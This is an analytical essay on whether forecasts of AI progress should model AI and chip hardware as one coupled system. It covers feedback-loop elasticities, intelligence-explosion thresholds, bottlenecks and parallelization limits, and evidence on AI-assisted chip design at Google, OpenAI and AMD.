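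The historical feedback was also too weak to make growth speed up by itself. Economists measure the strength of such effects with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output that follows from a one percent change in one input. Cunningham and colleagues look at how strongly an industry's existing level of technology affects how fast it improves further. Growth would speed up by itself if this elasticity were above one, but they report that it is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Progress would therefore slow down if research effort stayed constant, and chips kept improving because companies kept increasing that effort.

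The hardware trend might not last, because it describes what happened while research effort grew at its historical rate, and AI could change that rate. Suppose AI's share of chip-research tasks, f, rises from 10 to 50 percent over five years, and people move to the tasks that remain. By the 1 ÷ (1 − f) rule in METR's model, effort rises from 1.11 to 2 times its unassisted level, which adds about 12 percent a year to the growth of research effort. Unless computers took over design work just as quickly in the past, the historical trend leaves out some of this growth. A modeler can avoid double-counting by adding only the change in AI's contribution, which requires an estimate of how much AI contributed before.

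The trend in total compute may contain too much feedback, because much of the recent growth comes from a boom that AI's own progress set off. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that investors will stay enthusiastic, power will be available and communities will accept new data centers. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition ended at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also suggest that compute may not keep its current pace through 2030, and in their model a slowdown reduces algorithmic progress as well. Assuming a fixed trend can therefore make a forecast too early as well as too late.

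### Parameters nobody has measured

Every link that a modeler adds needs a number for its strength, and a bad number can do more harm than leaving the link out. METR gives an example from the AI Futures Model, where one parameter describes whether each doubling in the length of tasks that AI can complete gets easier or harder. Changing it alone could move the date when AI can do all of a project's coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa, who built METR's reduced version, accepts that a complex model can be more accurate, but warns that it can also be more sensitive to its assumptions, easier to overfit and harder to understand.

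Feedback through hardware would add several such numbers. In the simplest model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI improves algorithms while compute stays constant. To let AI also raise economic output, which then pays for more compute and data, they need five more elasticities:

- the response of output to AI capability
- the response of capability to training compute
- the response of capability to data
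- the response of algorithmic progress to compute for experiments
- the response of algorithmic progress to compute for running AI researchers

An estimate for training compute already exists, but there is little direct evidence on output. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. These five numbers also cover only buying more chips. A model in which AI designs better chips too would need more parameters, at least for how much AI adds to chip research and how much that research improves chips.

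Leaving AI's effect on hardware progress out of a forecast is the same as assuming the effect is zero. That is probably too low, since companies are already trying to apply AI to chip design. A modeler who has no measurement of the effect can still run the forecast with a low guess and a high guess. If the forecast date hardly changes, the simpler model is good enough.

The lack of data is also not specific to hardware. Davidson's estimate of the returns to hardware research rests on better data than the estimate for software, yet nearly all recent models include software research. Cunningham and colleagues write that they have almost no evidence on how much AI capability raises AI research effort, the most important parameter in their calculation, but they include it anyway.

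AI companies have started to publish some relevant figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. These figures should help measure the software feedback loop, but they won't show how much faster AI makes an engineer at a chip company. Estimates of hardware feedback may therefore remain guesses even if software feedback becomes well measured.

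### Does software matter more?

Chips contribute a modest part of the growth in effective compute. In the worked example where algorithms improve sixfold a year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, algorithms add 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, spending adds 0.30 and chips add 0.16. If AI doubled the contribution of chips to 0.32, the gap of four orders of magnitude would close in 2.9 years instead of 3.2. If the faster progress began only after the 27-month lag, the gap would close only about six weeks sooner. A modeler could reasonably decide that a six-week difference doesn't justify several extra parameters.

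Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports, from Kaplan's data, that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

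Because Kaplan said "most", Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations without contradicting him, as Vladimir Nesov points out in the discussion thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The Sonnet scores don't isolate the effect of algorithms either, because reinforcement learning also uses compute.

A more serious problem is that final training runs use only a small part of a lab's compute. At the earlier figure of 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, 10²⁶ operations cost about $25 million in chips. Even if the full cost were ten times that, it would be less than 1 percent of the roughly $40 billion a year that Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, and some pays for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only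 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A lab could therefore owe most of its progress to algorithms and still slow down badly if it stopped getting more chips.

How much of the credit belongs to compute is in dispute. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60 to 80 percent of overall AI progress, but lists compute for experiments among the inputs to algorithms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that more productive researchers would have given Anthropic a strong reason to expand its research compute too. In one model that Tadepalli uses,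 software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Doubling labor alone then raises the rate of progress by 46 percent, while doubling both inputs doubles it. Once Tadepalli counts the added compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The six-week estimate above treats the growth from algorithms as constant, so it is too low if more compute also speeds up algorithmic research.

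### Can software progress accelerate without more hardware?

The case for ignoring hardware would be strongest if AI could improve its own software so quickly that hardware progress had no time to matter. Cunningham and colleagues calculate what this would take. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI systems are enough to make capabilities grow faster and faster, without more human researchers, training compute or other outside inputs.

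In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves algorithms. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the strengths of its steps, and the loop sustains an acceleration when

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

If the product is below one, each improvement leads to too little further improvement to sustain the pace, so growth slows unless outside inputs increase.

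As in *GATE*, the return to research is the steady growth rate of the technology (here algorithmic efficiency) divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. A model gains about 6.5 points when its training compute rises by a factor of e, or 2.7. They assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The condition then becomes

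1 × x × 6.5 > 1

where x is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. It has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, for example, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies had not conclusively shown by then that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points. To meet the condition, the same 16 points would have had to raise productivity more than ninefold.

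Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the software loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they expect it to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. However, 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the latest models may add more per point than the early ones did.

The threshold is also sensitive to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve sixfold a year while research effort still triples, the return to research is 1.63 and the threshold falls to about 9 percent, almost exactly the estimated value. If they improve tenfold a year, another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the estimated value. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported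 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. The comparison of 9 with 15 percent suggests that the loop is within a factor of two of the threshold, but doesn't prove that it falls short.

The calculation holds training compute constant, so it can't show that feedback through hardware is weak. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the economic loops for simplicity and because they expect them to be slower, which is the lag argument again, but a slow loop can still be strong. Their fuller condition adds the economic loops to the software loop and requires only that the sum exceed one. At 9 percent per point, the software loop contributes about 0.56, so the economic loops would have to contribute the remaining 0.44. If extra money bought only training compute, each ECI point would have to raise compute budgets by about 7 percent to do this,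 and by less if some of the money also paid for experiments.

At 7 percent per point, budgets nearly triple over 16 points. Anthropic's compute spending has been quadrupling every year, so this isn't obviously out of reach. But most of the labs' spending is financed by outside investors rather than current revenue, and nobody knows how much of the growth in spending is due to better models.

Some algorithmic improvements also help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability stops rising once algorithms get ahead of the available compute, so even a sudden leap in software can't raise it further until more chips are available. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that such algorithms weaken the software loop but thinks the effect is small. He expects AI companies to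 measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training compute doesn't grow enough in that time to distort the measurement much.

All of these economic loops concern buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave a separate hardware research sector to future work, so their estimate provides no evidence about whether AI can make better chips. Because of the lag, that omission probably doesn't matter for a forecast of the next two or three years. Over ten years, chip research has time to respond, and better chips might add to a software loop that falls short by itself.

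## The case for modelling AI and chips as one system

The main reason to model AI and chips together is that feedback through chips adds to feedback through software, so the two might sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. This can be true even if AI does only a small part of chip research, as long as extra research effort improves chips about as much as it did in the past.

### The slowest loops are the strongest

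Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI can improve AI. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and everything else except compute. In the chip-technology loop, it does the research of companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (the machines that print circuits onto silicon). In the chip-production loop, AI builds and runs more factories and mines the raw materials, which also requires robots.

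Forethought gives very rough odds that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself:

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude, with energy captured on Earth |

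These odds assume that AI has fully automated the work in the loop, and they set aside human obstacles such as regulation and war.

AI will probably automate software research before chip research. AI companies own the data about how their researchers work, and they can test a new algorithm on a computer. Much of the knowledge in chip research is held by other companies and passed from master to apprentice, and many of the experiments are physical. Chip production probably comes last because robotics has progressed slowly. A forecast that includes only software covers the feedback loop that will probably start first but is least likely to keep accelerating.

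The odds depend on estimates of r, the number of times a technology doubles when the research effort put into it doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above one. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) puts r for software at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This estimate is based mostly on data about efficiency gains, where r ranges from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for problem-solving programs.

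For chips, Forethought starts with the return (r) of about 5 from Davidson's 2023 model. It assumes human thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs to chip research, which reduces r to 3. It then doubles r to 6, because better chips let companies train more capable models as well as run more copies of them, and lowers it to about 4, because improvements get harder to find. These adjustments are guesses, but most of them would have to be badly wrong to bring r below 1.

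In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r is about one before anyone improves the robots. Scarce raw materials could lower r, although in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

When several loops run together, their values of r add up. Forethought gives software and chip technology together a 75 percent chance of sustaining an acceleration, and all three loops 90 percent. The 75 percent is lower than it would be if the loops were independent. In that case, the chance that at least one of the two was strong enough would be

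1 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.825

and it would be higher still once we counted cases in which two weak loops succeed together. The estimate is lower because the loops can fail for the same reason. If extra intelligence turned out to be little help in research, for example, every loop would be weaker. This is the correlated uncertainty that most forecasting models leave out for hardware.

One of Forethought's scenarios shows how this could affect a forecast. AI-driven software research speeds up rapidly but reaches its limit after about three orders of magnitude of improvement, and progress then depends on chips. In the earlier worked example, the requirement for transformative AI was four orders of magnitude away. The software surge would leave one order of magnitude to cover, and the forecast for that last part would depend on how quickly chips improved and factories expanded.

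### Two technologies that fade alone

Adding values of r is a shortcut. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full argument. It models the economy as an "innovation network", where progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. Explosive growth here means growth that is faster than exponential, so the growth rate itself keeps rising.

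The simplest version has two technologies. Call them software, S, and hardware, H:

growth rate of S = S^(−β) × H^φ

growth rate of H = H^(−β) × S^φ

The exponent β measures diminishing returns, or how much harder a technology becomes to improve as it advances. The exponent φ measures spillover, or how much progress in one technology speeds up research on the other. For example, better chips can run more AI systems that do software research, and better software lets the same hardware run more AI systems that design chips.

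If β is 0.5 and φ is 0.6 for both technologies, and hardware never changes, software's growth rate is multiplied by 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, each time software doubles. After ten doublings, software is growing at 3 percent of its original rate. Hardware growth would slow in the same way if software never changed.

When both improve and each has doubled once, diminishing returns multiply the growth rate by 2^(−0.5) and the spillover multiplies it by 2^0.6. Together they multiply it by 2^0.1, which makes growth about 7 percent faster. After ten joint doublings, growth is twice as fast. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 0.93 years and the third 0.87. These times shrink by a constant factor, so even an infinite number of them adds up to only about 15 years. Mathematicians call the date at which the model's quantities become infinite a singularity. Nothing real becomes infinite, so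 the model must stop being accurate before that date.

When the two technologies have different exponents, growth explodes if the product of the β's is smaller than the product of the φ's. In the example, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so growth explodes. To see why, suppose hardware doubles once. Software can then double φ ÷ β = 1.2 times before its growth rate falls back to where it was. Those 1.2 doublings of software allow hardware to double another 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times. Each doubling of hardware therefore leads to 1.44 more, which is the ratio of the two products, 0.36 ÷ 0.25.

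A technology with strong returns can therefore make up for one with weak returns. Suppose software has a β of 1 and a φ of 0.5, while hardware has a β of 0.2 and a φ of 0.6. Each doubling of hardware supports only half a doubling of software, but that half doubling supports one and a half doublings of hardware. The product of the βs is 0.2 and the product of the φs is 0.3, so growth explodes. A modeler who looked only at software would expect progress to fade, because software very quickly becomes harder to improve.

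### The condition for a whole economy

Davidson and colleagues extend the network to four sectors: software research, hardware research, general research that raises productivity elsewhere, and the production of goods and services. With their estimates filled in, growth is explosive if

1 × f(software) + 5 × f(hardware) + 0.53 × f(general research) + 1 × f(output) > 1

where each f is the share of that sector's tasks that AI does.

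The sum measures how much AI labor comes back when AI labor doubles. AI labor is the total work that AI systems can do, and it grows when software becomes more efficient, when chips improve or when the economy buys more chips. The model combines AI and human labor in each sector as

(AI labor)^f × (human labor)^(1−f)

If AI does all software research, doubling AI labor doubles the research effort. The return to software research in this calibration is one, so software also doubles once, which doubles AI labor again. If AI does a fifth of the tasks, the same doubling of AI labor raises effort by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15 percent, and software improves by a fifth of a doubling. Hardware works the same way, except that the technology doubles five times for each doubling of research effort. Automation in the rest of the economy raises output, some of which pays for chips. General research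 has a smaller weight because its ideas have become harder to find at a much faster rate.

The estimates of returns come from *Algorithmic progress in language models* and from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that compared the growth of research effort with its results in several industries. Dividing one by the relevant weights gives the share of tasks at which growth becomes explosive:

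| Where AI does the tasks | Share needed |
|---|---|
| Software research only | About 100% |
| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software and hardware research equally | 17% |
| All four sectors equally | 13% |

When all four sectors automate equally, hardware contributes 5 of the 7.53 points, and without it the threshold would rise from 13 to 40 percent. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a short account for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating a hardware research task matters about ten times as much as automating a task in the production of final goods. But the weights give a ratio of five. Ten is close to the ratio between hardware research and general research, so they may have switched the two comparisons.

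Automation also raises growth long before growth becomes explosive. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. The effect is large because each round of feedback starts another. If a doubling of AI labor leads to a further half a doubling, that half leads to a quarter, and so on, for a total of 2 doublings. If the first round leads to 0.9 of a doubling instead, the total is 10. A model that omits feedback can therefore be badly wrong even if growth never becomes explosive.

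A single example makes the cost of leaving out chips clear. Suppose that AI does 80 percent of software research and nothing else. The sum is 0.8, so growth is not explosive. If AI also does 5 percent of hardware research, the sum becomes

0.8 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.05

and growth is explosive. AI could instead take over the last fifth of software research, but that would only bring the sum to 1. A modeler who decided that 5 percent of another industry's research was too small to include would get the long-run behavior of the system wrong.

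The difference would be smaller over ten years. Davidson and colleagues warn that when the feedback is only just strong enough, output may take many decades to diverge. Sums of 1.05 and 0.95 would produce almost the same growth for a long time, because growth would speed up very slowly in the first case and slow down very slowly in the second. The step from 0.8 to 1.05 matters for such a forecast mainly because it adds 0.25 to the sum, and much less because it crosses one.

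The simulations give a better idea of the timing. In the best-known one, AI fully automates software research and does 5 percent of the tasks in the other sectors, and Davidson and colleagues find a singularity within six years. The sum there is about 1.33, of which hardware contributes 0.25. If AI instead automates the same share of every sector, the singularity comes after 16 years at 15 percent and after 9 years at 20 percent. (The paper's text swaps these two numbers, but the caption of its figure has them in this order, and more automation should bring the date forward.)

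At 20 percent everywhere, the sum is 1.51, which is higher than in the six-year simulation, but the singularity comes three years later. The sum determines whether growth accelerates, while the date also depends on how fast each technology is improving at the start. Full automation of software research probably leads to an earlier date because algorithms already improve quickly.

### How much is the hardware weight worth?

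The case for coupling depends heavily on a weight of 5, which comes from the history of Moore's law. Chips became cheaper partly because engineers designed them better and partly because factories improved, with smaller transistors, new printing machines and fewer defective chips. The historical record does not separate these contributions, so the weight applies to design and manufacturing combined.

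This affects what counts as automating 5 or 20 percent of hardware research. If chip design makes up a third of the effort and AI takes over a fifth of the design tasks, AI does about 7 percent of hardware research, which adds 0.33 to the sum instead of 1. Some kinds of research also improve chips sooner than others. Forethought points out that factories can often start printing a new design immediately, whereas improvements at ASML go into new machines that must be built and installed before any chips benefit.

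The historical estimate also counts dollars, which pay for equipment as well as researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that r is lower if only labor increases. This matters because AI adds labor but not equipment. With Forethought's figure of 3 for thinking alone, AI would have to do 33 percent of hardware research for that sector to be enough by itself, and the threshold for all four sectors would rise from 13 to 18 percent. The earlier example would come out differently too:

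0.8 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.95

With Forethought's later figure of 4, the sum is exactly 1. The example therefore illustrates reasonably well how loops add up, but it is weak evidence that 5 percent of hardware research would be enough to push the sum above 1. The six-year simulation is more robust, because its sum is still about 1.23 with a weight of 3.

Physical limits might lower the weight further. Forethought estimates that chips can improve by about two orders of magnitude within the current way of making them. The full six orders would bring them close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy a conventional computer needs to erase a bit of information. At the growth rate of 1.45 times a year used earlier, two orders of magnitude would take more than 12 years. Feedback would shorten that time, but the improvement is still large enough for chips to affect forecasts for the 2030s. A model that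 assumed the same return for several orders of magnitude beyond that would be much harder to defend.

### If software turns out stronger or weaker

The calibration gives software research a weight of one, the value at which full automation is just enough. The evidence allows very different values. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research, but the 90 percent intervals together range from about 0.4 to 3.2.

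The estimates could be wrong in either direction. They come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the progress they attribute to software research may have depended on having more chips. That would make the real return with fixed compute lower. But most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make the real return higher. The data on research labor are also poor. One analysis approximated the amount of labor by counting the different authors who had published papers in a field.

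Chips matter most if the return to software research is low. If it is 0.5, fully automating software research would contribute only half of what an explosion needs, and AI would have to supply the rest elsewhere, for instance by doing 10 percent of hardware research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the software loop is still too weak to sustain itself, which is consistent with this case.

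If the return is high, chips developed with AI's help may arrive too late to matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* works through a case with full automation and a return of about 1.4. The efficiency of training first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. In the earlier example of chip development, AI's help took 27 months to reach a running chip, so software would reach that pace before the first of those chips arrived, unless a shortage of compute for experiments slowed it down first.

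Forecasters who doubt that software can accelerate alone have the most need for a model that includes chips. Yet many forecasters who expect slow progress keep hardware on a fixed trend, which is slightly awkward for their position. Anyone who gives the software loop even odds, as Forethought does, has to take seriously both the case where software accelerates alone and the case where it doesn't.

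### Tasks that only people can do

The 13 percent threshold looks surprisingly low, and it depends on the generous assumption that enough AI labor on some tasks can make up for any shortage of labor on the rest. If AI does 20 percent of the tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labor multiplies total research effort by 1,000^0.2, or about 4, and a millionfold increase multiplies it by about 16. The formula has no ceiling, so total effort can grow without limit even if AI never does more than a fifth of the tasks.

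Real research is unlikely to work this way. If a chip project needs both computer simulations and measurements by a technician, a million extra simulations will not replace the measurements. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is one in the formula used by Davidson and colleagues, and it is zero if extra work on one task can't replace any work on another. For values between zero and one, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the most that research capacity can reach, however much AI labor there is:

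L × (1 − α)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here L is human labor and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. Relative to what people could do by themselves, the ceilings are:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

The σ = 0 column matches the 1 ÷ (1 − f) rule in METR's model. At either value of σ, automating 20 percent of hardware research would modestly speed up chip progress but could not cause an explosion. The remaining tasks would eventually limit the pace, however many AI workers there were.

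Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are an important feature of the economics of AI, and that they would make the growth from a fixed amount of automation trail off. But they argue that automation need not stay fixed. If AI keeps taking over new tasks, the ceiling keeps rising, and they show that fast enough automation can still produce an explosion.

The reply is mathematically sound, but it means the model needs different inputs. The thresholds in the table above require only the share of tasks that AI does at one moment. With bottlenecks, the result depends on how quickly that share rises, and the share in turn depends on AI becoming more capable. Better chips help only indirectly. They let the same AI systems do more of the work they can already do, which brings research closer to its ceiling, but the ceiling rises only if companies also use the chips to train systems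 that can do new tasks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

Bottlenecks are therefore a strong reason to distrust the 13 percent figure as a forecast, but a weaker reason to leave chips out of the model. If software research stalls because some experiments need more compute, AI could relieve that shortage by improving chips or paying for more of them, which a model with a fixed hardware trend cannot represent.

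### Time around the loop

In the equations above, an improvement in software affects chip research immediately, and a better chip is used as soon as it is invented. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines what happens when these effects are delayed. Ord calls the time an improvement takes to go around a loop the loop's generation time. It ranges from seconds, when an AI rewrites the software tools around itself, to decades, when engineers develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines.

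Some of the earliest mathematical models of an intelligence explosion were about chips. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who keep Moore's law going and run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one, because the researchers now run twice as fast. The one after that takes six months, and so on, which fits infinitely many doublings into four years. Moravec later showed that a singularity does not require exponential improvement. It still occurs if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

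Ord proves that when improvements arrive in separate steps, a singularity requires the generation time to shrink toward zero quickly enough. Bigger improvements at each step can't make up for a delay that stops shrinking. Because making a chip always takes some minimum time, the chip loops can speed up growth but can't produce a singularity.

Solomonoff's example shows how much this matters over a few years. Suppose that six months of each doubling is factory work that nobody can shorten, and that only the other 18 months halve each time:

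| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 years | 2.00 years |
| 2 | 1.25 years | 3.25 years |
| 3 | 0.88 years | 4.13 years |
| 4 | 0.69 years | 4.81 years |
| 5 | 0.59 years | 5.41 years |
| 6 | 0.55 years | 5.95 years |

After four years, when the original version reaches infinity, the version with the delay has completed two doublings and is close to a third. It eventually settles at two doublings a year. After six years, chips are 64 times as fast as at the start, compared with 8 times under a fixed trend of one doubling every two years. The delay removes the singularity, but the coupled forecast still differs greatly from the independent one.

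The example assumes that AI does all the chip research from the beginning and that new ideas never get harder to find, so 64 times is far too optimistic a prediction. But it shows that ruling out a singularity doesn't justify assuming a fixed trend. A forecaster predicting when effective compute will rise by four orders of magnitude needs a good model of the next few doublings, and can ignore what happens in the limit.

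The same reasoning suggests that the six-year simulation is too fast. With a delay of 27 months, the chip-technology loop can complete only two cycles in six years. Shorter delays might allow three or four, but that is still far from the continuous response in the equations.

Ord also warns that returns measured over a limited period cannot show whether a process will eventually explode, because that depends on how it behaves far beyond the data. We can use sixty years of Moore's law to estimate how well chip research responded to effort at past speeds, but not how it would respond if the effort grew a thousandfold.

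### Can a million researchers work at once?

A related objection is that there may be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least make twice as much of the same product, but doubling the number of researchers may not double the number of discoveries. Two teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved no more than one team would have, so extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different parts and combine the results.

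Standard growth models already allow for some duplication. They might assume, for example, that a field needs four times as many researchers to progress twice as fast. But in these models, enough researchers could achieve any rate of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. However many of today's engineers join a project to improve a robot factory, they will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find a change, install it and test it before they know what to try next.

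Trammell therefore adds a limit:

useful research effort = the smaller of available effort and the effort that current tools can coordinate

Tools that raise this limit include simulators that let engineers test many changes at once and software that organizes teams of AI agents. What happens after AI automates research depends on how quickly such tools improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the usual models are right. If they improve more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

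This limit may have mattered little in the past because research effort grew slowly. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the number of researchers in the United States grew 100-fold over seven decades. After full automation, the current pace of efficiency gains could increase the number of automated researchers by the same factor in months or years. Historical estimates of r, for both software and hardware, provide little evidence about such a rapid expansion.

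AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of training, so Trammell expects that switching to AI could produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. But copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes and try the same ideas. Nobody has measured how many can usefully work together. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and recording when additional agents start to duplicate each other's work.

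The objection applies to the network model's research sectors, and it probably matters more for chips than for software. A team with enough compute can run a thousand training experiments at once, but the steps in making a test chip must happen in order. If this limit is tight, the hardware weight of 5 would be too high for the kind of rapid expansion that the simulations describe.

Yet the objection does not favor a fixed hardware trend. Some experiments take a long time because each calculation has to wait for the previous one, and Trammell names faster-running chips as a way to shorten them. More parallel processors would not shorten these experiments, so a forecast would need to separate speed from total computing power, and price-performance does not distinguish the two. The objection also mostly does not apply to the chip-production loop. A second factory that makes the same chip doubles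 the supply of chips rather than duplicating research. If AI and robots can build that factory, AI progress can still increase compute after extra researchers have stopped being useful.

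## Whether AI is speeding up the design and production of chips

AI has shortened several steps in chip design, in some cases from months to days. There is much less evidence that it has sped up chip manufacturing or the supply of memory, packaging and power. This matters for the coupled models because, by one estimate, better design accounts for only about 30 percent of the yearly improvement in AI chips.

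A chip begins as an architecture, which is a plan of its main parts and how data moves between them. Engineers then write code that describes the circuits in detail, verify that the code does what the architecture requires, and turn it into a physical layout. Tape-out is when they send the finished layout to the factory.

### AlphaChip and the layout dispute

The best-known example of AI in chip design is AlphaChip, which Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described in *Nature* in 2021. It does floorplanning, which means choosing where a chip's large blocks go. AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time and learns by trial and error, with higher scores for layouts with short wires and little congestion. In under six hours, it produced floorplans that the researchers judged to be at least as good as those of human experts in power use, speed and area.

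Mirhoseini and Goldie later founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence. *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, credits AlphaChip with cutting floorplanning from months to hours. Google has used AlphaChip to help design four generations of its AI chips, called TPUs.

Other researchers disputed how good the method is. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the system and tested it on public chip designs. Simulated annealing, an optimization method from the 1980s, often did better, as did a commercial layout program. Google's researchers replied that the test had left out pretraining, in which AlphaChip is trained on other chips before it starts on a new one, and used far less computing power. Google's strongest evidence comes from its own TPUs, whose designs outsiders can't examine.

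If the critics are right, floorplanning may still be much faster than when people did it by hand, but the speedup would come from conventional software, whose effects are already in the historical hardware trend. If Google is right, the gain is new, but it covers only one step of chip design. Sequoia Capital says that a whole design takes two to three years. If floorplanning took 3 months of a 30-month design, eliminating it would save only 10 percent of the time.

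### Smaller circuits at OpenAI and AMD

In newer results, language models rewrite the code that describes a circuit. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, a November 2026 post, describes how OpenAI's models improved Jalapeño, the company's first chip, and how OpenAI then applied the same approach at Nvidia's competitor AMD. Jalapeño is an inference chip, so it runs trained models rather than training new ones.

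凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that OpenAI began using its models on the Jalapeño chip in early 2025. According to the article, one redesigned multiplier takes up about 15 percent less area and finishes in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder is also about 15 percent smaller and takes the same time as before. OpenAI estimates that the changes together reduced the logic area of the chip's vector unit by about 13 percent and that of its matrix unit, which does most of the heavy arithmetic, by about 10 percent. The company confirmed the improvements in tests of the manufactured chip.

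These percentages apply to the logic in two parts of the chip. If the matrix unit's logic filled 40 percent of the chip and the vector unit's logic 10 percent, the saving would be

0.40 × 10% + 0.10 × 13% = 5.3%

of the total area. OpenAI could use that space for more arithmetic or make the chip slightly smaller. Five percent is a useful gain, but ordinary chip progress delivers as much in a couple of months.

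At AMD, the models worked on important blocks of a flagship GPU that engineers had already optimized heavily. Chip designers usually judge such changes by power, performance and area together, because improving one often makes another worse. The best results improved this combined measure by 14 percent. OpenAI says the work took less than five months, when it would normally take about a year. AMD has put some of the changes into designs recently sent for manufacture and is saving others for later versions. On blocks of AMD's next flagship processor for general computing, the gains were below 10 percent.

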